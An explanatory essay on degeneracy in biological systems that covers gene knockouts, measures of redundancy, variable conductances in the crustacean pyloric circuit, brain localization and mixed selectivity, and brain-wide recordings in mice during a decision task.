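A machine that keeps working after losing a part usually has a spare. An organism can manage without a spare if a part with a different structure can do the same job. Biologists call this degeneracy. The standard example is the genetic code. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and 61 of the 64 possible triplets specify an amino acid, the building block of proteins. Since there are only 20 standard amino acids, most are specified by more than one triplet.

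The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001) that degeneracy, in which different parts do the same job, occurs at every level of biology. They distinguished it from redundancy, in which identical parts do the same job. Two identical pumps on a fuel line are redundant, and either can always replace the other. Degenerate parts have only partly overlapping functions. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, gives the example of two pathways that break down glucose. Each can replace the other if necessary, but their overall effects on the cell differ. Some researchers use the two terms interchangeably, as Albert, DasGupta and colleagues note in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* (2011).

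Edelman and Gally explained the difference by contrasting engineering with evolution. An engineer decides in advance what each component is for, eliminates irrelevant interactions, and adds identical backups where a failure would be dangerous. Natural selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce, whichever of their parts are responsible, so one part can contribute to several functions and several different parts can contribute to the same function. A biologist who asks for *the* function of a gene may therefore be assuming that it has only one, which only a designer would have ensured.

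### Genes that organisms can live without

Much of Edelman and Gally's evidence came from knockouts, experiments in which geneticists disable a gene. In some studies, up to 30% of knockouts had little or no visible effect, even though biologists had thought some of these genes were important. Some people born unable to make albumin are also healthy, although it is the most abundant protein in blood plasma, carries fatty acids and hormones, and helps keep water in the blood vessels.

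These cases suggest that something else does the missing part's job, but other explanations are possible. The job may not matter in a laboratory, where animals have plenty of food and no predators. Or the harm may be too small to notice in a few dozen mice but still large enough for selection to act on.

Geneticists can get better evidence by disabling two genes at once. Edelman and Gally give the example of two fruit fly proteins. Fasciclin I, on the surface of nerve cells, helps the cells stick together, and Abelson kinase, an enzyme inside the cell, attaches phosphate to other proteins. Flies that lack only one of these proteins have no gross defects in the layout of their nervous system, but in embryos that lack both, many nerve fibres fail to grow along their normal routes. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020), a paper about the brain, calls such effects "superadditive"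 and attributes them to several structures being able to support the same function.

The fly experiment also rules out mild laboratory conditions as the whole explanation, because losing both proteins did serious harm under the same conditions. It doesn't quite prove that the two proteins do the same job. Each loss might weaken the growing nerve fibres in a different way, with serious harm only when the two are combined. Many of the harmful gene pairs in yeast involve two parts of one protein complex, rather than two parts that can replace each other. To distinguish these possibilities, biologists have to find out what each protein does when the other is missing.

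### Whether selection needs degeneracy and must produce it

Edelman and Gally also claimed that degeneracy is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it. They argued that it is necessary because selection needs variation to act on. If only one structure could do each essential job, nearly every change would be harmful. With degeneracy, a population can accumulate different versions of a system that work equally well now but might not if conditions changed.

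Whitacre describes simulations that support this reasoning. Simulated organisms with redundant proteins tolerated mutations well, but further mutations could give them few new traits. Organisms with degenerate proteins also tolerated mutations, and further mutations could give them many new traits. The proteins' functions added up to the same total in both cases, so the difference came from how the functions overlapped.

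Selection, though, needs only inherited differences that affect reproduction. If some bacteria have a faster version of a transport protein than others, the faster version can spread even if no other protein can do that job. Whitacre suggests more cautiously that degeneracy may be a precondition of evolvability, the capacity to keep producing useful inherited variation. This is more plausible, although the simulations are abstract and identical copies can also lead to something new, as when a duplicated gene gave rise to the yeast pump's Vma3 and Vma11.

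The claim that selection inevitably produces degeneracy is stronger. Selection doesn't favor one structure over another if both have exactly the same effect on reproduction, so wherever several structures would work, evolution is likely to produce more than one. The overlap may not last, because exact spares tend to disappear, as most duplicated genes do. A part that also has its own job is more likely to remain, since losing it would do harm. This may be why organisms have so many parts whose functions partly overlap instead of many exact spares. But as Whitacre acknowledges, nobody knows how much of organisms' overall ability to withstand damage comes from degeneracy.

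### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy

In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to measure both properties. They used mutual information, which is the amount that one thing reveals about another. It depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If an outcome has possible values with probabilities p, its entropy is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between a group of elements A and an output O is:

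MI(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O)

The last term is the entropy of A and O taken together. To measure the effect of A on the output and not the reverse, researchers inject random variation into A and see how much of it reaches O.

Redundancy is the amount by which the elements' separate effects add up to more than their joint effect:

R = Σ MI(one element; O) − MI(all elements; O)

Degeneracy involves groups of every size. If n elements contributed independently, a group of k elements would on average carry k/n of the total information. Degeneracy adds up how far real groups exceed this:

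D = Σ [average MI(k elements; O) − (k/n) × MI(all elements; O)]

The sum runs from k = 1 to k = n.

Three switches can illustrate the difference. In the first circuit, each switch controls its own lamp. In the second, all three control the same lamp, as on a staircase, so flipping any of them turns it on or off. The third circuit has two lamps. The left switch changes the left lamp, the right switch changes the right lamp, and the middle switch changes both. Someone sets one, two or three of the switches by tossing a coin for each, leaves the others alone, and looks at the lamps:

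| Circuit | Bits from one switch | Bits from two | Bits from three | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lamps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One shared lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two lamps, overlapping switches | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For the two lamps, the degeneracy is (1 − 2/3) + (2 − 4/3) + (2 − 2) = 1. Flipping the left and right switches together does what the middle switch does, so different parts can produce the same result. If any one switch breaks, the other two can still produce all four patterns of light.

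The last two circuits have the same degeneracy because they are so small. If the staircase lamp gets a fourth switch and the pair of lamps gets a second left switch, the degeneracy becomes 1.5 for the staircase and 1.83 for the pair. The staircase is still more redundant, scoring 3 against the pair's 2. This fits what Tononi and colleagues intended, which was for degeneracy to be highest when elements can affect the output in similar ways but also independently.

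The measure is almost unusable for real organisms. Albert and colleagues point out that a network of 100 elements has more than 10^30 groups to test, and that a redundancy score doesn't identify which elements are redundant. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, tested the measure on model networks of ten genes. In the simplest version, cutting connections increased the score because the measure treated genes stuck in one state as if they were robust. The problem disappeared when every gene occasionally switched at random.

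Albert and colleagues propose a measure that needs only a wiring diagram. It is the share of links that can be removed because another route has the same overall effect, activating or repressing. The measure is practical for thousands of genes, but it can miss what a link does. For example, it counts the direct link from X to Z in a feed-forward loop as redundant because X can also reach Z through Y. But when Z needs both inputs, the direct link lets Z switch off without delay. An alternative route in a diagram is therefore weak evidence that two connections do the same job.

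### A stomach rhythm with many possible settings

Crabs and lobsters have a small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that controls the muscles of the stomach. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order. In lobsters the cycle takes about 1.5 seconds. Each neuron's behavior depends on its ion channels, proteins that let charged particles cross the cell membrane. Conductance measures how much current a type of channel can carry, and researchers also use it to describe the strength of a synapse.

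Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, investigated how precisely an animal has to set these quantities. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from no effect to nearly complete control of the receiving cell. Then they simulated every combination:

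| Circuits | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Neurons fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measured features of the rhythm also match recordings from 99 lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The percentages depend on which neurons and strengths the researchers tried, so they don't show how likely a random circuit is to work. The variety among the working circuits is more informative. All 150 possible combinations of the model neurons could produce a realistic rhythm, and six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested. In one pair of circuits with very similar rhythms, every conductance the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three.

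Some features were tightly constrained, however. The synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neurons was strong in only 0.1% of the realistic circuits, and it is weak in real animals too. Circuits with fast, medium and slow rhythms had different versions of the pacemaker neuron, but every version of the other two neurons appeared in all three groups. The tempo therefore depends largely on the pacemaker neuron, even though no single setting of the whole circuit is necessary.

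Real animals vary as well. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the conductance of a particular channel, in the same identifiable neuron, differed severalfold between animals. In another model of the circuit, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found 100 sets of 34 conductances that all produced a normal rhythm, though individual conductances varied many-fold across the sets. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports that seven of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the allowed range in a set of more abstract circuits with closely matched timing.

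Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, doubted that a database of models could settle how real circuits are built, and concluded that the question was still open. Their caution is reasonable, because neither the simulations, which show that very different circuits could produce the rhythm, nor the measurements, which show that single conductances vary, establish that real animals use the whole range of working settings. A living circuit also has to respond properly to many chemical signals that alter its neurons, and Prinz and colleagues accept that this could rule out some settings that worked in their simulations.

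Circuits that look alike under normal conditions can respond very differently to stress. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, note that at extreme temperatures the pyloric rhythm "crashes" in different ways in different animals. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, explains that heat changes the speed of chemical reactions and the properties of molecules, so its effect depends on each animal's mixture of channels. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls the hidden differences "cryptic". A circuit has far more adjustable properties than its rhythm has features, so a researcher who records only the rhythm can't tell which combination of properties produced it.

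### Why the average circuit may not work

Biologists usually measure something in many animals and report the average. This makes sense if there is one correct value and the differences are measurement errors. But if different animals work with different combinations of values, averaging each value may give a combination that no animal has and that wouldn't work in any of them.

Suppose a circuit produces the right rhythm only when the product of two conductances is 16. One animal has conductances of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. Their averages are 5 and 5, which have a product of 25, so a circuit with the average conductances would not produce the right rhythm. If the rhythm depended on the sum instead, averaging would be safe, because 5 and 5 add up to 10 just as 2 and 8 do. Whether averaging is safe therefore depends on the shape of the region of settings that work, which biologists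 usually don't know beforehand.

Jorge Golowasch, Mark Goldman, Larry Abbott and Eve Marder demonstrated this in 2002 with model neurons. They varied five conductances at random and collected the neurons that fired exactly one spike in each burst. A model neuron with the average conductances of this group fired three spikes per burst. The working settings lay in a region so curved that their average fell outside it. The region of working settings also has an intricate shape in the more detailed models by Fournier and colleagues.

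Bernard argues that averages of experimental effects can mislead in the same way. Suppose a researcher blocks one type of potassium channel in many animals and finds that the rhythm weakens on average. The rhythm may depend heavily on that channel in some animals, while blocking it may have no effect in others. The average then describes neither group, and it gives the false impression that the channel plays the same moderate role in every animal.

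One remedy is to look for all the settings that fit the data, not just the best one. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, do this by simulating a model with many settings and training an artificial neural network to work backwards from the output to the settings that could have produced it. They applied the method to the pyloric circuit, varying the neurons and synapses together, and used the results to suggest how a change in one property could compensate for a change in another. The average of two conductances hides this kind of relationship, but plotting the animals in the example above shows that the product of their conductances is always 16.

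### Why nearly perfect systems might vary

Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimization and variability can coexist* that animals can have different settings and still perform nearly perfectly, because some changes near the optimum hardly affect performance. If they are right, variation between animals need not count against efficient coding and other theories that assume nearly perfect performance, even if there is a best setting and selection has found it.

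Suppose that performance F depends on K parameters, θ₁ to θ_K, and is best when they have the values θ₁* to θ_K*. Close to the top of a smooth hill, the ground curves away like an upside-down bowl, so:

F ≈ F_max − ½ Σ H_ij (θ_i − θ_i*)(θ_j − θ_j*)

The sum covers every pair of parameters i and j. The numbers H_ij form a table called the Hessian, which describes how sharply the hill curves in each direction. Its diagonal entries show how much performance falls when one parameter changes alone, and the others show how the effects of two changes combine. The table's eigenvectors are the combinations of parameters that affect performance independently, and its eigenvalues measure how sensitive performance is to each combination.

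Take two such combinations, a and b, both zero at the optimum:

F = −½ [100a² + 0.01b²]

The sensitivities are 100 for a and 0.01 for b. If a is 0.01, the loss is ½ × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.005. For b to cause the same loss, it has to be 1, since ½ × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005. So b can vary 100 times as much as a, although performance is 10,000 times as sensitive to a as to b. The range of variation depends on the square root of the sensitivity because the loss increases with the square of the distance from the optimum.

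Bauer and colleagues applied this to a model of the pyloric circuit with 20 parameters, which set the numbers of different ion channels. They judged performance by how close the rhythm's period, or the share of each cycle a neuron was active, came to a target. The sensitivities spanned a factor of about 10^10, so some combinations of parameters could vary about 100,000 times as much as others for the same loss. But this calculation applies to small changes. A combination that can vary so widely may leave the region where the bowl is a good approximation, and the intricate shapes that Fournier and colleagues found suggest this can happen.

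Bauer and colleagues warn that the loose directions are usually *combinations* of parts, so their looseness doesn't mean an animal could do without the parts themselves. In the example, let x and y be the changes in two types of channel, with a = (x + y)/√2 and b = (x − y)/√2. If x increases by 0.7 and y decreases by 0.7, a stays at zero and the loss is only 0.0049. If x increases by 0.7 and y doesn't change, the loss is about 12.25, or 2,500 times as much. Both channels matter a great deal, and each can vary only if the other compensates. The researchers give the example of a gene network that controls fruit fly development. It has many loose combinations, but removing a gene would still impair the network's performance, even if everything else readjusted.

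To predict how much animals should vary, Bauer and colleagues assume that parameters vary as widely as they can while average performance stays at a given level. The probability of each setting is then proportional to e^(F/T), where T is small when selection is strict. Each combination, tight or loose, lowers performance by T/2 on average, so K combinations lower it by KT/2 in total. In the example with a and b, if T is 0.01, then a typically varies by about 0.01 and b by about 1, and the average loss is 0.01. When there are many parameters with a wide enough range of sensitivities, average performance can be as close to perfect as one likes while the settings still vary substantially.

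The same reasoning can explain where variation is absent. Bauer and colleagues calculated how much visual information 1,141 light receptors would gather in different arrangements. A regular grid was better than any random arrangement they tried, but only slightly, so the rather disordered receptors in a human retina lose very little information. Insects have a separate lens for each point they sample, and the spacing determines the size of the lenses, which strongly affects how blurred the image is. Disorder would therefore harm their vision, and insect eyes are almost as regular as crystals. This explains the contrast well, although biologists already knew about both kinds of eye.

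The argument shows that variation doesn't refute optimisation. It is weaker as evidence for optimisation, because a system that is merely good enough would also vary, and drift could spread the settings out too. A better test would be to calculate the tight combinations in advance and measure them in many animals. If the theory is right, they should be nearly constant even where the individual conductances differ severalfold. Variation in the loose combinations would be much less informative, since almost any theory allows it.

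### One rule behind different settings

Degeneracy contradicts the idea that each function belongs to one part and each part has one function. It also contradicts the idea that every healthy animal has the same correct settings, apart from some noise. But a systems-level reductionist can give up both ideas and still hope that a common rule explains why the different settings work.

The pyloric circuit offers a plausible rule of this kind. Bauer and colleagues recount that models predicted neurons would need feedback to remain stable, with a neuron's electrical activity controlling how many channels it makes. Biologists have since established that such feedback exists. Suppose that a neuron's activity is the sum of two conductances, x and y, and that its target is 10. If activity is too low, the neuron makes more of both channels at the same rate, and if it is too high, it makes fewer:

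dx/dt = dy/dt = k(10 − x − y)

Here k is a positive number that sets the speed of adjustment. A neuron that starts with conductances of 2 and 4 will settle at 4 and 6, and one that starts at 6 and 0 will settle at 8 and 2. Both reach the target, but each keeps its initial difference between x and y. The rule is the same integral feedback that regulates blood glucose, and it explains why neurons with the same activity can have different channels.

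Real neurons have many more channels, and a rule that works for one neuron may not keep a whole circuit in rhythm. Prinz and colleagues suggested that animals might regulate the network's performance, perhaps using signals from the muscles it drives, but did not settle whether rules acting within each neuron would be enough.

Some generalisations also hold across circuits with different settings. Fournier and colleagues randomly changed the conductances in each of 100 models. In every model, the rhythm was more likely to survive changes to the synapses than proportionally similar changes to the neurons' own channels. Onasch and Gjorgjieva built thousands of model circuits from pairs of neurons that inhibit each other. They needed only a few of a circuit's conductances to predict how it would respond to some disturbances.

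These results are much more useful than a catalogue of individual circuits, but some predictions still depend on the details. Someone who knew the feedback rule and its target could predict that both neurons in the example would reach an activity of 10. To predict the effect of a drug that blocks the first channel, they would also need to know that this channel supplies 4 units of the activity in one neuron and 8 in the other.

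## Whether brain regions have functions of their own

The neurons in a brain region can differ from one animal to the next while the region does the same job in all of them. Degeneracy within a circuit is therefore compatible with localization on a larger scale, where one area is used to recognise faces, another to understand sentences and a third to prepare movements. The earliest persuasive evidence for localization came from patients with brain damage.

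In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe of a man who had understood speech but for about twenty years had said almost nothing except "tan". He then found damage in nearly the same place in a second patient, who could say only five words. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back, in the left temporal lobe, who spoke fluently but made little sense and had trouble understanding other people.

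In 2007, Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned both preserved brains and found damage that Broca could not see. It ran deep below the surface and affected fibres connecting the front of the brain with the back. People with damage only in Broca's area usually recover much of their speech.

### What a double dissociation proves

Wernicke's patients had roughly the opposite problem from patients who understand speech but can't produce it. This counts against the explanation that speaking might just be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern a double dissociation: damage in one place impairs task A but spares task B, while damage in another place does the reverse.

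A double dissociation is good evidence that two tasks don't depend equally on the same tissue. However, it doesn't prove that each task has a part of its own. Suppose that five cells in a row all contribute to both tasks:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to task A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Contribution to task B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

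An animal can do a task if its surviving cells contribute a total of at least 10 to it. Destroying cells 1 and 2 leaves 6 for task A and 12 for task B, so the animal fails only at A. Destroying cells 4 and 5 makes it fail only at B. A neurologist might conclude that each task has its own centre, although the row has no boundaries.

The psychologist David Plaut described a similar result in 1995, using an artificial neural network that mapped written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections mainly affected abstract words, and severe damage to another set mainly affected concrete ones, although neither set was dedicated to one kind of word.

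### Areas for faces and sentences

Brain imaging lets researchers look for specialised areas in healthy people. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned 15 people with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood flow that follow neural activity. In 12 of them, they found an area on the underside of the brain that responded much more to faces than to other objects. They called it the fusiform face area.

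A brain area can respond to faces without helping people see them. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues got more direct evidence from a patient who had electrodes in the brain to prepare for epilepsy surgery. When they passed a weak current through the face area, the patient said the face of the doctor in the room had turned into somebody else's. Other objects changed much less. In 2017, another team stimulated face-selective sites in a different patient, who then saw faces on a box and a ball.

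These experiments are the best evidence that a small area of the human brain has a specialised function, because changing its activity changed what people saw in the way localization predicts. Some of the effect may have come from connected areas, since current can also trigger signals in the fibres that leave a site. The specialisation also seems to depend on experience. Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-selective areas, as expected if cortical areas share a common algorithm.

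Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues make a similar case for language. They locate each person's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences with activity when the person reads lists of made-up words. These areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond to both speech and writing but hardly at all to arithmetic or music. Language and arithmetic are also separable in patients, since some people who have lost nearly all their language through brain damage can still do arithmetic.

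In 2012 Fedorenko, John Duncan and Kanwisher found that Broca's area contains patches that respond to language next to patches that respond to many kinds of difficult task. The traditional area is therefore the wrong unit to assign a function to. The patches' exact positions vary between people, so averaging several brains makes the whole area look as if it does everything.

However, Fedorenko's group has found no clear division of labour among the language areas. For example, they all respond to both word meanings and grammar. There is therefore stronger evidence that the network as a whole has its own function than that any single area in it does.

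### Fodor's modules

Psychologists often use "module" in a different sense, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A Fodorian module is a mental system that works quickly and automatically on one kind of input. Most importantly, it is encapsulated, meaning that it can't use information from the rest of the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

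Fodor expected such systems to have a characteristic basis in the brain, but he counted them as modules because of how they handled information. An encapsulated system could in principle consist of neurons scattered across the brain, and an area that specialises in faces could still use a person's expectations about who is in the room. Kanwisher's evidence therefore supports localization without showing that the face area is a module in Fodor's sense. Fodor also thought that reasoning and forming beliefs were not modular at all, so his theory offers little support for dividing the entire mind into parts.

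### Regions with many uses

The classic evidence against localization comes from Karl Lashley, who removed pieces of cortex from rats in the 1920s and tested them in mazes. The rats' learning suffered roughly in proportion to the amount of cortex they lost, and the location of the damage made little difference. Lashley concluded that large parts of the cortex can substitute for one another in complex learning.

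Lashley's critics pointed out that a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. A larger wound to the cortex removes more of these senses, so it could impair the rat more even if every area were specialised. Lashley accepted that some areas were specialised, since rats without visual cortex couldn't tell patterns apart.

Brain imaging poses a different challenge to the idea that brain regions have functions of their own. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson reviewed 1,469 imaging experiments in 11 domains, such as vision, language, memory and emotion. A typical region of the cortex was active in about nine of these domains. When he divided the cortex into nearly 1,000 smaller regions, each was still active in about four on average. Anderson argues that evolution and learning keep finding new uses for existing circuits, a process he calls neural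 reuse.

The data combined results from many people, which can make neighbouring patches with different functions look like one versatile region, as Fedorenko found in studies of Broca's area. This probably explains some of the overlap, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it. A region could also have a single function, performing one basic operation that many tasks need. That would fit systems-level reductionism well, but for most regions nobody has identified the operation.

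Reuse makes it risky to infer what someone is doing from which regions are active. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack worked out how much activity in Broca's area reveals. In a database of imaging experiments, 166 of 869 comparisons involving language had activated the area, or 19.1%, compared with 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. If someone is as likely as not to be using language, then seeing activity in Broca's area raises the probability to:

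0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) = 69%

This is useful evidence, but it leaves a 31% chance that the person is doing something else.

Luiz Pessoa, another neuroscientist, argues that functions belong to networks whose members change from moment to moment. The amygdala is known for its role in fear, but it also takes part in attention and in judging how valuable something is. On Pessoa's view, its role depends on the areas it is interacting with at the time, so no single label describes it accurately.

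His examples are good evidence against simple labels such as "the fear centre". But the members of a network can't be interchangeable, or it wouldn't matter which areas joined, so a theory of shifting networks still has to explain what each area adds. Localization would be hardest to defend if an area responded to the same input by different rules in different networks, because even a complete description of its behaviour in one task would not predict its behaviour in another.

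### Neurons that respond to mixtures

Many single neurons are also hard to label. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term "mixed selectivity" to work by Rigotti and colleagues on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where neurons respond to combinations of variables. The mixture is linear if the neuron adds up the separate effects of each variable, and nonlinear if its response to one variable depends on another.

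Nonlinear mixtures can be very useful. Suppose that an animal sees two cues, one after the other, and each is either black (0) or white (1). It should turn right if they differ and go left if they match:

| First cue | Second cue | Neuron A (first cue) | Neuron B (second cue) | Neuron C (both white) | A + B − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
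| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 exactly when the animal should turn right. A later neuron can calculate it as a weighted sum of its inputs only if they include neuron C, because no weighted sum of A and B alone gives the right answer in all four cases. *Neural population coding* explains that nonlinear mixing makes it easier for other areas to extract many kinds of information in this way.

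*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a task of this kind, in which mice ran through a virtual maze and had to compare a cue with one they had seen earlier. The researchers also recorded from mice that ran the same maze without having to compare cues, and concluded that the mixed cells emerged as mice learned the task. The cells' responses therefore depend on what the animal has learned to do as well as on where the cells are.

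Mixing can also make it hard to predict a neuron's behaviour from simple tests. In the inferior colliculus, a midbrain structure for hearing, some neurons prefer sounds that rise in pitch and others prefer sounds that fall. *Neurons in the inferior colliculus use multiplexing to encode features* reports that this preference changed with a sound's speed and loudness, and did not predict how the neuron would respond to animal calls with similar changes in pitch.

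Mixed neurons are more common in some brain regions than in others, and the count depends on the definition. *Multidimensional Neural Selectivity in the Primate Amygdala* reports that only 11 of 308 neurons (4%) responded to combinations of a picture's category and value without responding consistently to either. Another 51 responded to a combination as well as to category or value separately. Including them raises the share to 20%.

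A region full of neurons with mixed selectivity might still have a distinct function, since it could mix only certain variables. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* accordingly treats specialised circuits as compatible with mixed selectivity. However, mixed selectivity undermines attempts to find a region's function by labelling its neurons one at a time.

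### Language without the usual tissue

Language can develop without the tissue that usually supports it, so the function does not belong permanently to that tissue. Fedorenko's group studied a woman known as EG, who has no left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke very early in life. She has normal language, and her right hemisphere responds to it much as the left does in most people. Her left frontal lobe is intact and responds to arithmetic but not to language. The researchers concluded that the frontal language areas need the temporal ones in order to develop.

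In 2022, Elissa Newport and colleagues reported the same shift to the right in young people who had left-hemisphere strokes around birth. Their language areas were nearly a mirror image of the usual ones.

Language normally develops in the left temporal lobe, but it can develop elsewhere if that lobe is missing. The alternative location isn't arbitrary, and the change has to happen early, since adults who lose the same tissue often have lasting difficulties with language. A systems-level reductionist can accept this by saying that the adult brain has specialised parts and that development determines where they go. But then a map of the parts in one person will not always be right for another.

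### Recording throughout the mouse brain

Imaging studies average over many thousands of neurons, while most recordings from single neurons cover only a few regions. Laboratories tend to choose regions they already expect to be important, and each laboratory uses its own tasks. Twenty-one laboratories formed the International Brain Laboratory in 2017 to record from the whole mouse brain during one standard task. Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues (2017) described the plan in *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*.

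*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice in twelve laboratories. Over 699 insertions, Neuropixels probes (thin silicon shafts with about 1,000 recording sites each) recorded 621,733 units across 279 areas. The paper's abstract and The Transmitter's *Everything everywhere all at once* call all of these units neurons, but many combine signals from several cells. Only 75,708, or 12%, were well-isolated single neurons. The main analyses used 62,857 of these, from 201 regions.

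In each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right side of a screen, and the mouse had to move it to the middle by turning a small wheel under its front paws. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a delay for a wrong one. The patch varied from very clear to invisible. For blocks of 20 to 100 trials, it appeared on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse that remembered recent trials could do better than chance even when it saw nothing. The mice were right on 81% of trials overall and on 59% of those with an invisible patch.

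The researchers looked for signals related to four variables: the side of the patch, the mouse's choice, the feedback (water or noise), and the movement of the wheel. They used several methods, including these:

- **Decoding:** a program learned to predict the variable from the activity of a region's neurons, and the researchers tested it on other trials.
- **Single neurons:** they checked whether each neuron's activity changed with one variable while the others stayed the same.
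- **Pooled activity:** they combined neurons from all the mice and compared the region's average activity, again controlling for the other variables.

The table gives the number of regions, out of 201, with a significant signal:

| Variable | Decoding | Single neurons | Pooled activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | 40 (20%) | 19 (9%) | 104 (52%) |
| Choice | 172 (86%) | 120 (60%) | 115 (57%) |
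| Feedback | 198 (99%) | 193 (96%) | 200 (over 99%) |
| Wheel speed | 163 (81%) | – | – |

Visual signals were much less widespread than signals about feedback or movement, although the exact share depends heavily on the method. Decoding results can reflect a different variable from the one being tested. Since the mice were right on 81% of trials, someone who knew only which way a mouse turned could name the side of the patch 81% of the time. A region with a perfect signal for choice and no visual information could therefore look visual. The single-neuron test avoids this problem but can miss weak signals spread over many cells. Pooling is more sensitive, but it can't show whether a result holds in each mouse.

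Among individual neurons, 0.5% responded to the side of the patch and 4% to the coming choice. A neuron counted as responsive only if it passed two statistical tests. Meshulam and colleagues multiplied the tests' error rates and expected one false positive in 20,000 neurons. But both tests used the same recordings, so their errors aren't independent, and the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. That might make a few regions look visual by mistake, but it's too low to explain the choice signals, which occurred in 40 neurons per 1,000.

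Visual signals also spread in an orderly way. They appeared after about 34 milliseconds in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, 42 in the primary visual cortex, and 57 and 78 in two other visual areas. Several midbrain and hindbrain regions followed at 100 to 120 milliseconds. The response was brief in the visual areas and built up gradually in the later regions. The International Brain Laboratory's *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025) says that the map challenges the traditional hierarchical view of the brain. That claim is fair for choices, but the visual signals largely followed the traditional route at first.

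The feedback signals are harder to interpret because mice lick when they get water, and many regions showed a rhythm of about ten cycles per second that closely followed the licking. Much of the apparent reward signal may therefore reflect movement. In most regions, more than half of the neurons had activity related to movements of the nose, paws, pupils or tongue.

### Expectations in a quarter of the brain

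In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) used the same experiment to find where the brain tracks which side is more likely. One theory was that the brain combines this expectation with visual evidence only at the last stage, in areas that make decisions. Another was that the expectation is available at every stage.

The researchers tried to decode the expectation in the half-second or so before the patch appeared, when the mice were holding the wheel still. Neural activity and expectations both drift slowly, so they can seem related by chance. To account for this, the researchers compared each result with results from made-up sequences of trials that the mouse had never seen.

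They found the expectation in 73 of 242 regions, or 30%. About 12 regions would pass by chance, because the test allowed a 5% error rate for each. A stricter analysis that also used images of activity across the surface of the cortex left 58 regions, or 24%. These included the visual thalamus, the primary visual cortex, and areas for planning and movement. The side of the patch could be decoded from 40 regions, and 25 of these also carried the expectation.

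Posture and eye position can't fully explain the expectation signal, unless the cameras missed something important. Findling and colleagues could decode the expectation from videos of the mice in 38% of the sessions they checked, so the mice may have leaned or looked towards the likely side. But part of the signal remained in the neurons' activity after they subtracted everything the videos could predict.

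A fairly simple rule described how the mice formed their expectations. After each trial, they seemed to update the estimated probability of the right side, π, according to their latest choice:

new π = (1 − α) × old π + α × (1 if the mouse chose right, 0 if it chose left)

If α is 0.2 and the estimate starts at 0.5, three choices to the right raise it to 0.6, 0.68 and then 0.744. So a short rule can describe a signal spread over dozens of regions, and researchers can find the rule without finding a part responsible for it. Early visual areas also carry expectations, which counts against the idea that they are encapsulated, although Fodor could reply that the relevant module is larger than any of them.

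### Evidence and movement

Signals about movement are so widespread that they can hide other signals. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, separated the two by training mice to keep still while they watched moving stripes. The stripes' speed fluctuated every 50 milliseconds, and the mice had to lick a spout when they noticed a lasting increase. If they moved too early, the trial ended.

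The researchers recorded 15,406 units in 51 brain regions of 15 mice. At least half of the neurons responded to licking itself. Smaller groups, between 5% and 45% of the neurons in a region, followed the small changes in speed while the mouse was still. These groups were in most regions, including parts of the frontal cortex, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, but not in the centres that directly control the mouth and tongue.

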